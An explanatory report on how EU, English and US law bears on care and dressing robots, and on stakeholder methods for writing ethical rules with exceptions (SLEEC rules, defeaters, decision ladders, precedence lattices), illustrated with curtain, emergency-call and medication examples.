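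A care home must therefore notify its residents, and any visitors whose faces or voices the robot analyses. A son who buys the same robot for his mother is not a deployer and owes her no notice under the Act. If a home-care agency places the robot in her house, the agency is probably the deployer, even if another company runs the software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) link authority to responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, and do not require technical control. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

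Reading a sign about emotion recognition does not mean a resident has consented to it, and the care home still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

Staff have more protection because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out. The Act makes an exception for medical or safety reasons, but this would hardly cover a robot that judged whether a nurse seemed irritable. A care home is a workplace, and a camera pointed at a resident will often also record the carer beside her, so the safe rule is to analyse only the resident.

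The Act lists emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other things. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. It also allows a provider to keep selling a system after that date without meeting the duties if the first unit of the same model was lawfully on the market before then and the design does not change significantly. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

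An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The European Union's 2026 amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Software that stops the robot's arm when a collar tightens round someone's neck would qualify, but software that talks a user through a recipe normally would not.

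The same amendment takes machinery out of this part of the AI Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. Their example is a forklift truck whose AI system fails to recognise a person, and a robot arm beside someone's face raises the same concern. The change does not affect emotion recognition, which is high-risk because of its use, not the product that contains it.

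| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act: ban on emotion recognition at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: notice of emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | In force until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Main requirements apply from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for emotion recognition | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
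| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Due by 2 August 2028 |

### Machine or medical device

DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old machinery Directive and the Regulation that replaces it. A robot that reaches the market on 19 January 2027 must meet the Directive, and one that reaches it on 20 January must meet the Regulation.

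Several of the new requirements cover how robots interact with people as well as whether they injure them. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer of a robot with "self-evolving behaviour" (roughly, one that learns) must, where relevant, design it to respond to people suitably, for example through speech, gestures or facial expressions. The robot must also tell its operator what it is about to do and why. The manufacturer must take account of the psychological stress that people may feel when interacting with the robot, and keep it within its defined task and space.

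The duty to explain applies only to operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A woman who tells her dressing robot what to do is operating it. If a carer gives the instructions instead, the woman may be only an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone. The robot would then have to explain its actions to the carer but not to the woman being dressed. A rule writer who cares about dignity should extend the explanation to her, although the Regulation may not require it.

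Robots of this kind must also be able to record data about the safety decisions their software makes, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data are kept for a year. The data may be used only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this duty would not entitle a family member to look up what happened on a particular night. The Regulation does not specify whether the record has to include camera images, and data minimisation is a reason to leave them out where sensor readings would be enough.

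Manufacturers who use machine learning for a safety function, such as stopping the arm before it hits someone, need an outside assessment if the system keeps changing its behaviour. The Regulation excludes machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories. This exclusion may cover a prototype like ALMI in a test flat, but not in somebody's home. The Regulation also excludes some household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners, but it is less clear whether this applies to a home robot with an arm.

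Some care robots are also medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, this depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in the product's labels, instructions and advertising. Medical purposes include monitoring or treating a disease and compensating for an injury or disability. A robot could therefore be a medical device if its maker sold it to compensate for paralysis of the arms, but not if its maker sold the same robot as a general convenience. Software that only promotes general well-being is not a medical device, but a function that monitors Parkinson's disease probably is.

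Makers of medical devices have to produce clinical evidence, and devices in the higher risk classes need an outside assessment. Medical devices also remain in the part of the AI Act that no longer covers machinery. If a medical device needs an outside assessment, its safety-related AI will have to meet the Act's own high-risk duties from August 2028.

### Dignity, capacity and refusal in care

In England, regulation 10 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 requires registered care providers to treat the people they look after with dignity and respect, which includes ensuring their privacy and supporting their autonomy and independence. The regulation applies to home-care agencies and care homes, but not to families or to companies that only sell robots. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, cannot prosecute for a breach of regulation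 10 alone, but it can take other action, such as placing conditions on a provider's registration.

Regulation 10 mostly requires providers to use their judgement. In law, dignity has worked best as a reason for prohibiting practices that people already agreed were wrong. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga report that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights first agreed to ban practices such as torture, then used dignity to justify the bans. They also report that lawyers agree little, if at all, on what dignity requires of lawmakers and judges. A provider cannot tell from regulation 10 whether its robot should knock or ask permission to enter. The Commission's guidance is more specific on one point, that a person's privacy matters just as much when they are asleep, unconscious or unable to make decisions.

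The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, requires everyone to assume that a person aged 16 or over has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. A person lacks it if, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it or communicate her choice. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she cannot.

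The robot's developers therefore have two fixed duties. They may not have the robot treat a refusal as invalid merely because it is unwise, or merely because the user has dementia. A man with mild dementia who refuses an ambulance may be able to make that decision, so a stored diagnosis cannot by itself invalidate his refusal. The robot can ask him whether he knows where he is and whether he hit his head, but no current law makes it a competent judge of his answers. If there is a legal ground for sharing the answers, it can pass them to a human who is competent to judge them.

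If a person lacks capacity, anyone acting for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive action would achieve the same purpose. Her past and present wishes, her beliefs and her values all count in judging her best interests. Section 5 of the Act protects carers from liability if they take reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity, and reasonably believe both that she does and that their action is in her best interests.

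The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them the support they need to exercise it. Article 22 protects them from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, wherever they live, and requires states to protect their health information. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that states should replace decisions based on a person's best interests with decisions based on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. On this view, a carer who cannot ask a woman what she wants should try to work out what she would have said, rather than what would be good for her.

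The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but English courts apply the Mental Capacity Act where the two differ. Not every government accepts the committee's interpretation, and critics ask how it would work for someone whose preferences nobody knows. The convention binds states rather than robot makers, but rule writers still have a good reason to record users' wishes before an emergency, because both the convention and the Act depend on knowing them.

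### A robot bought by an American household

In the United States, the main federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most health-care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It normally covers the data from a robot that a hospital supplies to monitor a patient, but not the data from the same robot if the patient's son buys it from a shop. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that deceives its customers about privacy, and some makers of health products must report data breaches.

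Some state laws require consent before a company collects certain personal data. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. Ordinary photographs do not count as biometric identifiers. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Act covers visitors as well as the buyer, so a robot that identifies everyone who comes to the door could give each neighbour a claim. The Act has no emergency exception, so a company that wants its robot to recognise the user's face or voice after a fall needs her written release beforehand. In Washington State, the My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting consumer health data, unless the company needs the data to provide what the customer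 asked for.

European law bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, so a rule writer there starts by looking for an exception. In the United States, the rule writer has to find out who supplied the robot and which state the user lives in, because the legal duties depend on both.

### What standards add

A standard is an agreed technical document written by a standards organisation rather than a legislature. Ignoring one is not in itself illegal, and following one does not excuse a breach of the law. However, a buyer can make a standard binding by contract, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. If the EU has formally recognised a standard for a particular law, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements of that law that the standard covers. Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti's *Normative-Aware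 Ontology for Assistive Robotics* presents software that ranks binding law above official guidance, and guidance above standards.

ISO 13482 covers the physical safety of personal care robots. The 2014 edition applies to robots that fetch things, support the body or carry people, but not to medical devices. It explains how to handle hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. A robot could meet this edition in full and still violate someone's privacy, for example by dressing them in front of an open window. ISO has been preparing a replacement that covers service robots more generally, so a contract should state which edition it means.

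BS 8611:2023, a British guide to the ethical design of robots that replaced a 2016 edition, comes closer to that problem. It recommends that designers treat ethical hazards much as they treat physical ones, by identifying what could harm people's psychological or social well-being, estimating the risk and reducing it. Examples include deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on the robot. Because it is a guide, it makes recommendations rather than setting requirements that a product can pass or fail.

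IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for finding the values of the people a system affects, ranking those values and turning them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. ISO has adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. A company can show that it followed each step, but the standard does not determine whether privacy or speed comes first.

### From duties to rules

Once sorted, the main European and English duties lead to quite different entries in a rule set.

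| Duty | Kind | What the rule writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not infer incapacity merely from a diagnosis or an unwise choice | Fixed | Never lets "has dementia" cancel a refusal |
| Tell people about emotion recognition, if an organisation deploys the robot | Fixed for care robots | Keeps distress detection off until the person has had notice |
| Do not infer the emotions of staff | Exception for medical or safety reasons | Limits the analysis to the resident |
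| Do not use health data | Exceptions include explicit consent, care and vital interests | Names the exception for each transfer |
| Assume that the user has capacity | Exception if someone shows that she cannot make this decision now | Follows her answer and sends doubts to a human |
| Use only the data that are necessary | Judgement | Chooses text, voice or video for each purpose |
| Treat people with dignity and respect | Judgement | Asks users what this means for each task |

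The notice duty has an exception for detecting crime, but that exception is irrelevant to care robots. Sorting the duties therefore depends on the product as well as the legal text.

### An unresponsive, undressed user

A woman lies undressed on her bedroom floor and does not answer when her robot speaks to her. She lives alone in England, and a home-care agency supplied the robot. It can send a text alert, open a voice link or show live video to the agency's support team.

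The agency is allowed to send the team an alert. Her unresponsiveness is health data, but she appears physically unable to consent and her life may be at risk, so the vital-interests condition applies. The GDPR permits this message but does not require it. The obligation comes from care law, because the agency must provide safe care and could be liable for negligence if its robot detected her and did nothing.

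ALMI's sample rule requires a call for emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. According to Calinescu and colleagues, a defeater forbids the call during those four minutes if the user does not assent. If the developers recorded silence as a lack of assent, the rule would delay help for an unconscious person just as it would for someone who had said no. The law does not treat an unconscious person's silence as a refusal, so the robot needs separate measures for "refuses" and "does not answer".

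The law also limits what the agency may do with any video. The woman keeps her full right to privacy under regulation 10 while she is unconscious. Only people who need to see her to help may watch, and this does not automatically include her daughter or everyone in the support office. If the agency wants to keep a recording afterwards, it needs a separate reason, because the emergency justifies only what is necessary to protect her.

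Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned some AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images without consent. The ban does not cover a live camera that shows her body. It also does not cover software that blurs the picture, because the European Union's 2026 amendment excludes changes that do not expose more of the body. The Act would not normally apply to an English agency, but an agency in France could rely on this reading.

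The robot may show video only if video is necessary, and no statute specifies when it is. The agency could argue that a worker has to see whether she is breathing, bleeding or caught in a garment, and that an ambulance service would ask about these things. Someone defending her privacy could reply that an unresponsive person needs an ambulance whatever the video shows, so a text alert with her address would be enough. Both arguments are plausible, but the second is weaker if the robot often mistakes sleep for unconsciousness, because a brief look might then spare her a visit from strangers. The agency would need to know the robot's false-alarm rate before it could defend either choice.

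The law also does not specify how long the robot should wait for an answer. She may be deaf, asleep or without her hearing aids, so one unanswered question is weak evidence that she cannot communicate. The Mental Capacity Act requires reasonable steps, which might mean speaking louder, flashing a light or checking the watch for a pulse. If the watch detects no pulse, even a few more seconds of checking would be hard to defend. The Act also protects a person who holds a reasonable belief, but it does not make clear whose belief counts when software opens the link before any human has looked.

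The case is hardest if she told the agency last year that she never wanted to be on camera. An advance decision under the Act is binding only if it refuses medical treatment, and video is not treatment. Her statement is still evidence of her wishes, which anyone judging her best interests must consider. The GDPR's vital-interests condition does not mention earlier refusals. In Ireland, her statement would probably carry more weight, because the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 requires those acting for her to give effect to her past and present will and preferences as far as practicable. But she may have been thinking of being filmed while dressing on an ordinary morning, not while lying unconscious on the floor. The agency can avoid guessing by asking her, when it installs the robot, whether the support team may look at her if she is on the floor and cannot answer.

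## Deriving rules from principles with the people affected

An agency that asks a woman, when it installs her robot, whether the support team may look at her after a fall has settled one hard question in advance. Before it can ask such questions, somebody has to work out which situations will bring her wishes, her privacy and her safety into conflict. Townsend and colleagues propose a method for this. A group of stakeholders, meaning people whom the robot affects or who have relevant expertise, works through five stages:

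1. Identify the principles that matter for this robot in this setting.
2. Find a proxy for each principle, connect the proxies to the robot's capabilities, and write first rules.
3. Look for concerns, which are ways in which following a rule could damage a principle.
4. Identify conflicts and, where possible, resolve them by adding defeaters.
5. Label the rule, assess its impact on each principle, and go back to stage 3 if the new version raises new concerns.

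### From a principle to a first rule

At the first stage, the group can draw principles from moral philosophy, law, professional codes, technical standards, religious teaching and local custom. For the dressing robot, Townsend and colleagues choose beneficence (doing the user good), non-maleficence (not harming her), autonomy and privacy. The setting affects what each principle means. Privacy in a bedroom partly means not being seen, which hardly matters for software that approves loans.

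The robot cannot detect or perform these principles directly, so the group looks for proxies. In this example, the proxies for autonomy are the user's assent or consent and her instructions. The proxies for non-maleficence are her psychological and physical well-being. Those for privacy are visual privacy (not intruding while she is undressed) and informational privacy.

Roboticists then explain what the hardware and software can do, and the group considers how each capability might affect each proxy. Voice recognition supports autonomy because it lets the user give orders and assent. Speech lets the robot reassure her, which can affect her psychological health. An infrared motion sensor may hardly affect her privacy, but a camera that does the same job could film her undressed.

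A rule about recognising faces is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them, but the group can ask the developers to add a capability, or to remove one that causes trouble. Calinescu and colleagues report that ALMI's developers, after considering published ethical and legal frameworks, added a check on whether a fallen user assents to an emergency call.

The connections between proxies and capabilities suggest preliminary rules, which usually have no exceptions yet. For example, connecting the user's instructions to the curtain control produces the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. Two other rules are that the robot tells the user when it cannot find a garment, and that it video-calls the support team when she is distressed and fully dressed.

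### Adding exceptions to the curtains rule

The first version of the curtains rule simply requires the robot to obey the user, which favours autonomy. At the third stage, the group looks for situations in which obedience would do harm. Because this robot dresses people, its user may be undressed when she gives the order. The group therefore records privacy as a concern but keeps the rule. A data protection impact assessment can help to find such concerns, as can the ethical impact assessment that UNESCO recommended in 2021. The group also considers legal duties at this stage. For example, a rule that relies on distress detection creates a duty to tell the user about the detection.

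At the fourth stage, the concern becomes a conflict, because the robot cannot both open the curtains and keep them closed. Townsend and colleagues rely on the stakeholders' considered judgement of whether autonomy or privacy matters more in the particular setting, rather than ranking the two in general. In their example, privacy matters more while someone is dressing, so they add a defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why.

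At the fifth stage, the group labels the rule with the kinds of reason behind it, such as legal or cultural. It also records whether the rule helps or harms each principle, and can grade the severity of the effect as high, moderate or low. Refusing the order harms autonomy. It may also cause the user high distress, which Townsend and colleagues rate as a severe harm. Because the distress is a new concern, the group returns to stage 3 and eventually adds a second defeater, which has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

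Townsend and colleagues label both defeaters "ethical" and "social", and publish these marks for their effects:

| Step | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when told | no mark | no mark | no mark | no mark |
| Unless the user is undressed: refuse and say why | − | − | + | + |
| Unless she is highly distressed: open them | + | + | − | no mark |

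Adding these marks up would be misleading because they don't show how serious each effect is. A minus for privacy could mean a glimpse from a passing car or a clear view from a whole row of houses.

The final version has a gap, whether or not distress should outrank privacy. If the user is already highly distressed when she gives the order, perhaps because a sleeve has caught on her arm, the robot opens the curtains at once without telling her that she is undressed. No version has the robot ask whether she minds being seen, although Townsend and colleagues connect asking permission with assent and dignity. As a further exception, they mention that the robot could safely open the curtains at night if the lights are off.

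One of two shorter rules in the same table is that the robot closes the curtains when dressing the user, unless they are on the third floor or above. The exception is labelled "social" and has a plus for both autonomy and privacy. The privacy plus assumes that nobody can see in at that height, which is wrong if there is a tower block across the road. The user would know about the tower block, but a group meeting in a university might not think of it.

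The other rule, which has no exception, is that the robot informs the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. Townsend and colleagues label this rule "legal" and "ethical", and give it a plus for transparency, explainability and psychological health. The plus for psychological health is a guess, because some people would find it unsettling to learn that a machine is assessing their mood.

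### The philosophy behind the method

Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that people have several basic duties with no fixed order of importance. They use seven of his duties: fidelity (such as keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an action wherever it applies, but another can outweigh it. A carer who has promised to visit at noon has a reason to arrive on time, and she still has that reason if she stops to help someone who has collapsed in the street.

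Some philosophers think Ross's list of seven duties is too long. A utilitarian would derive them all from benevolence. Townsend and colleagues reply that such critics dispute only whether the duties are fundamental, so rule writers need not wait for the dispute to end. This is a good defence of the list, but the dispute still matters when duties conflict, because a utilitarian can at least try to compare the user's distress with her exposure on a single scale of welfare, while a follower of Ross has to rely on judgement. The list also omits autonomy and privacy, the two principles that first conflict in the curtains rule, so Townsend and colleagues add them from bioethics and human-rights documents.

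One way to turn a duty into a rule is specification, an idea associated with the philosopher Henry Richardson. Specifying a principle means narrowing it by stating what it requires, of whom and in what circumstances. For example, "respect privacy" might become "keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed". The rule doesn't follow from the principle by logic alone, so people have to judge whether it is faithful to the principle. In doing so, they may change their understanding of the principle itself. A group might start by thinking of privacy as not being seen, then meet a user who doesn't mind her neighbour seeing her, and realise that it had meant control over who sees her.

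The "unless" clauses come from defeasible reasoning, in which people draw a conclusion from what they know and withdraw it if they learn something relevant. This differs from ordinary deductive logic, where extra information never cancels a valid conclusion. For example, if the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it has a reason to open them, but the conclusion that it should do so may no longer follow once we add that she is undressed. Horty treats reasons as default rules of this kind, each of which holds unless a stronger one applies and supports an incompatible action.

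When privacy outweighs a user's order, the order still counts as a reason, which is why the refusal has a minus for autonomy. Another kind of defeater removes the reason altogether. If the words "open the curtains" came from a television drama, the user gave no order. Rule writers should distinguish the two cases, because a user deserves an explanation when the robot refuses an order, but not when it ignores the television.

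Defeasible reasoning does not determine which default is stronger, and some versions of it allow conflicts that nobody can resolve. Townsend and colleagues accept that discussion may expose deeper disagreement, in which case they want the group to identify it and agree on a policy for proceeding despite it. Calinescu and colleagues add that disagreement over requirements may be a reason to cancel a robot, and they regard cancelling it for that reason as a good outcome. Townsend and colleagues also hold that the process makes its result legitimate even if some people still disagree. This is plausible only if the people who must live with the result had a real part in the process.

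### When to stop adding exceptions

The curtains rule has two exceptions so far, and it is easy to think of more, some of which would need exceptions of their own. The user may be in her underwear, which she may or may not count as undressed. The window may face a brick wall. She may want to wave to someone outside for help.

Horty doubts that anyone could write a rule with every qualification built in, and points out that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory one. Townsend and colleagues agree. They assume for simplicity that the initial list of principles is complete, but argue that specifying those principles can never be finished. A rule that covered every circumstance would be too long for anyone to learn or use.

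The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are more optimistic. They think a principle can be complete if it refers collectively to the reasons that could override it, instead of listing them. For example, the robot should open the curtains unless there is a good enough reason not to. A sensible carer could follow that instruction, but a robot needs a measure for each exception, so developers would still have to list the exceptions.

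Townsend and colleagues therefore suggest that the group stop when it is reasonably obvious that a rule needs no further relevant refinement, or when more work would not increase anyone's confidence in it. But that confidence depends on who is in the group. Engineers who have never needed help dressing may run out of objections when someone who needs it every morning could name several more. In 2026 Calinescu and colleagues were still calling for formal stopping criteria. Until these exist, a group can test its confidence by showing the rule to someone who didn't help write it, ideally someone who would have to live with it. The group should also record the exceptions it considered and rejected, so that others can revisit the rule when an unexpected case arises.

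### Four interviews about a rehabilitation robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues used the five-stage method to write rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The patients there have diabetes and must follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The robot counts their exercise repetitions with a camera, reminds them about meals, and receives heart rate, activity and glucose readings from a smartwatch. The researchers drafted the rules themselves, interviewed four experts individually, and used their responses to revise the rules into a final set of nine.

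All four experts worked in areas related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC rules. The researchers recruited them by convenience sampling, choosing suitable people who were easy to reach. They interviewed no patients or nurses. For each rule, they asked the experts whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour and whether its principles and labels were right. At the end, they asked which rules were missing.

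The interviews improved the rules. Under the rule for starting a training session, the robot closes the door if the patient cares about privacy. After suggestions from two experts, the researchers added that if the room is too warm, the robot asks the patient whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session starts. If not, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, because exercising in the heat could be dangerous.

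One expert also helped add a rule for a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising. The robot encourages the patient to continue, unless they have said they prefer to exercise in silence. But tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar, and the rule has no exception for it. The researchers expect other parts of the robot's software to deal with severe physical problems, and the smartwatch might detect a falling glucose level. A person with diabetes would probably still have asked why the robot first responds with encouragement.

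The experts disagreed about whether an exception to a data-sharing rule concerned autonomy. Under the rule, the robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request. The exception is that if the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised to have the data, the robot refuses and explains why. The researchers had given this exception a mark for autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserved autonomy. The researchers followed the first expert, and the published exception has marks only for privacy and explainability. The remaining expert pointed out that a principle might apply to the patient, the person asking or both, so the researchers added this information to the marks.

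The two views are compatible, since a law that requires consent can also protect people's control over their own affairs. But the classification could affect later revisions. A group that thought the exception protected only autonomy might weaken it whenever sharing the data would help the patient enough. If the exception is a legal duty, the group needs a legal ground for sharing, however great the benefit. The rule is already labelled "legal", so the researchers could have kept the autonomy mark, without weakening the rule, to remind later readers that the decision belongs to the patient.

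A patient might have cared more about what the robot says when it refuses. If the robot tells a daughter that her father has not consented, she learns that he is keeping something from her.

De Sanctis and colleagues report that the final expert suggested only minor changes, so stopping there seems reasonable by the test of confidence. However, the experts shared a field, so their agreement is better evidence that specialists find the rules clear than that the rules are complete. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may miss ethically relevant situations. They later tested software that enforces the rules, but these tests could not reveal such gaps because they compared the robot's actions with the rules as written.

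### Starting from an incident

Rule writers can also start from an incident and work out how the people and equipment involved could respond. This approach comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Resilient strategies for socially compliant autonomous assistive dressing robots* (Parnell, Merriman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a critical event that disrupts robot-assisted dressing. The robot's response to such an event has to be socially and legally acceptable as well as effective.

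Parnell and colleagues combined a computer language for writing rules with a Strategies Analysis Diagram, a chart of the different ways to carry out a task and the conditions that favour each. The combination gives engineers requirements about the surroundings and the situation. If a collar tightens round the user's neck, for example, the robot might loosen the fabric, ask her what is wrong, or call the support team by voice or video. The best choice would depend on whether she can speak, how quickly the team answers and how undressed she is, so the robot would need to measure all three. The researchers also intend the chart to give stakeholders specific points to discuss, which is easier than asking them what they think about privacy.

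*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies a related tool, the decision ladder, to a robot whose user refuses medication. The left side leads up from an alert to a diagnosis. A timer goes off, the robot tells the user her medicine is due, she refuses it, and the robot checks whether the medicine is critical to her health. At the top, people predict the consequences and decide whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first. The right side leads down from their decision to the tasks and procedures that carry it out.

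The ladder uses the human-factors researcher Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Townsend and colleagues leave the first two to the robot and the third to people, because it requires understanding the wider context. They also warn against simply counting the reasons for and against each option, since one reason can change how much another matters.

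A decision ladder usually has one way down, but theirs ends up with four:

| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent | Administers it and calls support immediately |
| Critical | Can wait | Administers it and calls support within two hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Leaves the user alone and counts the refusal |
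| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

They suggest that a similar process would work for dressing, where a user might reject a garment and the robot could offer another. The process might also improve the curtains rule, because a group that had to list every option before choosing one might notice that the robot could offer the user a dressing gown and then open the curtains.

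The medication rules also show how much the choices at the top of the ladder depend on who takes part in making them. The first two rules have the robot administer a medicine that the user has refused, without anyone checking whether she has the capacity to refuse it. In England, an adult with capacity may refuse treatment even if the refusal endangers her, so a care agency there could not adopt these rules as they stand. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choices in their example are morally correct, and they leave interviews with stakeholders to future work. At one point they include patients among the people to consult, but when they discuss the stakeholders in this case, they name doctors, nurses and carers.

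### Who should take part

The original 2022 method by Townsend and colleagues has a much broader list of participants: users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, developers, designers, ethicists, philosophers, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. However, they present the curtains rule as a proof of concept and do not report who, if anyone, took part in deriving it.

Trials of the method's tools have also involved mainly professionals. *LEGOS-SLEEC (2025)* describes an experiment in which eight professionals wrote rules in a formal language. Two were engineers, and the others came from medicine, law, psychology, philosophy, ethics and safety analysis. None took part as a care recipient. The participants found the language difficult and slow to use, and often had to guess what had caused an error. A nursing-home resident would probably find it even harder. Users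 should be able to discuss situations in everyday words and leave the formal language to engineers.

Each participant knows different things. The user knows whether she minds the neighbour. An engineer knows whether the robot can distinguish an undressed person from one in pale pyjamas, and a lawyer knows which exceptions the law rules out. Carers may notice things that the user cannot report. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise (2026)* reports that, in a trial of a conversational robot in dementia care, carers used what they knew of residents' changing cognition, past traumas and daily routines to help determine when the robot should start, pause or redirect a conversation. Such knowledge would matter even more for a robot that undresses people, since some users may have been assaulted.

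Relatives and other staff should also be consulted. Zhong and Schmiedel considered the values of people affected only indirectly by their nursing-home robot as important as those of the residents. Equal weight makes sense when a group is collecting concerns, but when the group decides who may see or touch someone's body, that person's own view should count for more.

If the person receiving care is absent, the others have to imagine what she would want. Townsend and colleagues (2025) recommend the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Participants choose rules as if they did not know their own position in society, so any of them might turn out to need care. The paper cites experimental evidence that this encourages people to reason about fairness, but it cannot teach participants what it is like to need help with washing or dressing. In the Hong Kong survey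 by Lee and colleagues, people who needed help and people who did not had different preferences about who should bathe them, so a group of independent adults could reason fairly and still misjudge who the person would want to bathe her.

Other people may accept losses of dignity and autonomy on a patient's behalf. If a patient in the rehabilitation centre asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she cannot eat, unless her glucose is low. De Sanctis and colleagues scored this rule as negative for both dignity and autonomy, but kept it because it prevents harm and supports the diet. Nobody asked the patients whether they agreed. Some might, because they joined the programme to get that kind of help, while others might want the robot to tell them the risk and let them decide.

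Another rule in the dressing example also lets categories take the place of a person's wishes. It has the robot choose clothing by the user's cultural preference and "gender type", unless she advises otherwise. A user who can speak can correct a bad choice, but someone who has lost her speech after a stroke may have to wear whatever the robot picks. It would be better to find out what she likes before the robot first dresses her, from her own signs if possible and otherwise from people who know her well.

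Even a group that sets out to include users may miss those most affected by the rules. Zhong and Schmiedel invited residents after an information session about their project. That was reasonable for a robot that walks people to therapy, but people who cannot get dressed without help are less likely to attend such a session. A group writing rules for a dressing robot would have to visit them in their rooms, look at the window with them and ask who can see in.

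## Deciding which requirement gives way

If a group looks out of the window with the user and finds that the neighbours can see in, it has to decide whether the robot should obey her or keep her from view. People have proposed several ways to settle such conflicts, and one case shows how five of them differ.

A woman is undressed, and her dressing robot detects distress in her voice. It can call the support team by voice, call by video, or make no call. A video call would give the team the most information but would also expose her the most. She has agreed to voice calls, but nobody has asked her about video.

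### Exceptions in order of importance

The five-stage method uses "unless" clauses to settle conflicts in favour of whichever requirement stakeholders judge more important in the setting. Townsend and colleagues call this importance "salience" and, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, assess it by what is at stake in the case. Stakeholders would ask whether letting a support worker see this woman would help her enough to justify the loss of privacy, without having to decide whether safety matters more than privacy in general.

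The preliminary rule for video calls covers only a user who is fully dressed, but a group could extend it. When the user is distressed, the robot would call by video. If she is undressed, it would call by voice instead, unless she cannot speak, in which case it would still use video. The last exception that applies determines the type of call. If she is crying while partly undressed because a sleeve has stuck, the robot makes a voice call. If a collar has tightened round her neck and she can only gasp, it makes a video call so that the team can see her.

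The main advantage of a rule like this is that the user can read it and object to it. But a later exception also overrides the earlier ones in combinations that nobody discussed. Suppose the group adds an exception for when the user says "don't call anyone". If they put it last, the robot obeys a woman who has a head wound and says this in confusion. If they put it first, the exception for undress overrides it, and the robot makes a call that an undressed woman has refused.

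### A fixed order of precedence

The group could instead rank the requirements once and apply the same ranking everywhere. Borboni and colleagues, at the University of Brescia, do this for robots that support rehabilitation at home. Their software arranges requirements in seven tiers:

1. binding law
2. guidance from regulators
3. mandatory standards
4. recognised clinical or organisational guidelines
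5. the institution's policies
6. clinical protocols
7. rules for the device itself, such as runtime safety and limits on the user interface.

In an arrangement called a constraint lattice, a higher requirement can override or block a lower one, and no chain of overrides may lead back to its starting point. Before an action, the software checks that the requirements are logically consistent and looks for evidence such as valid consent. It then allows the action, allows it with precautions or blocks it, and records which requirement was decisive.

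In one example, a stroke patient is due to exercise at home with a caregiver, and the session requires video. The software finds no consent to video for that purpose and blocks the session, because data-protection law ranks above the clinical protocol.

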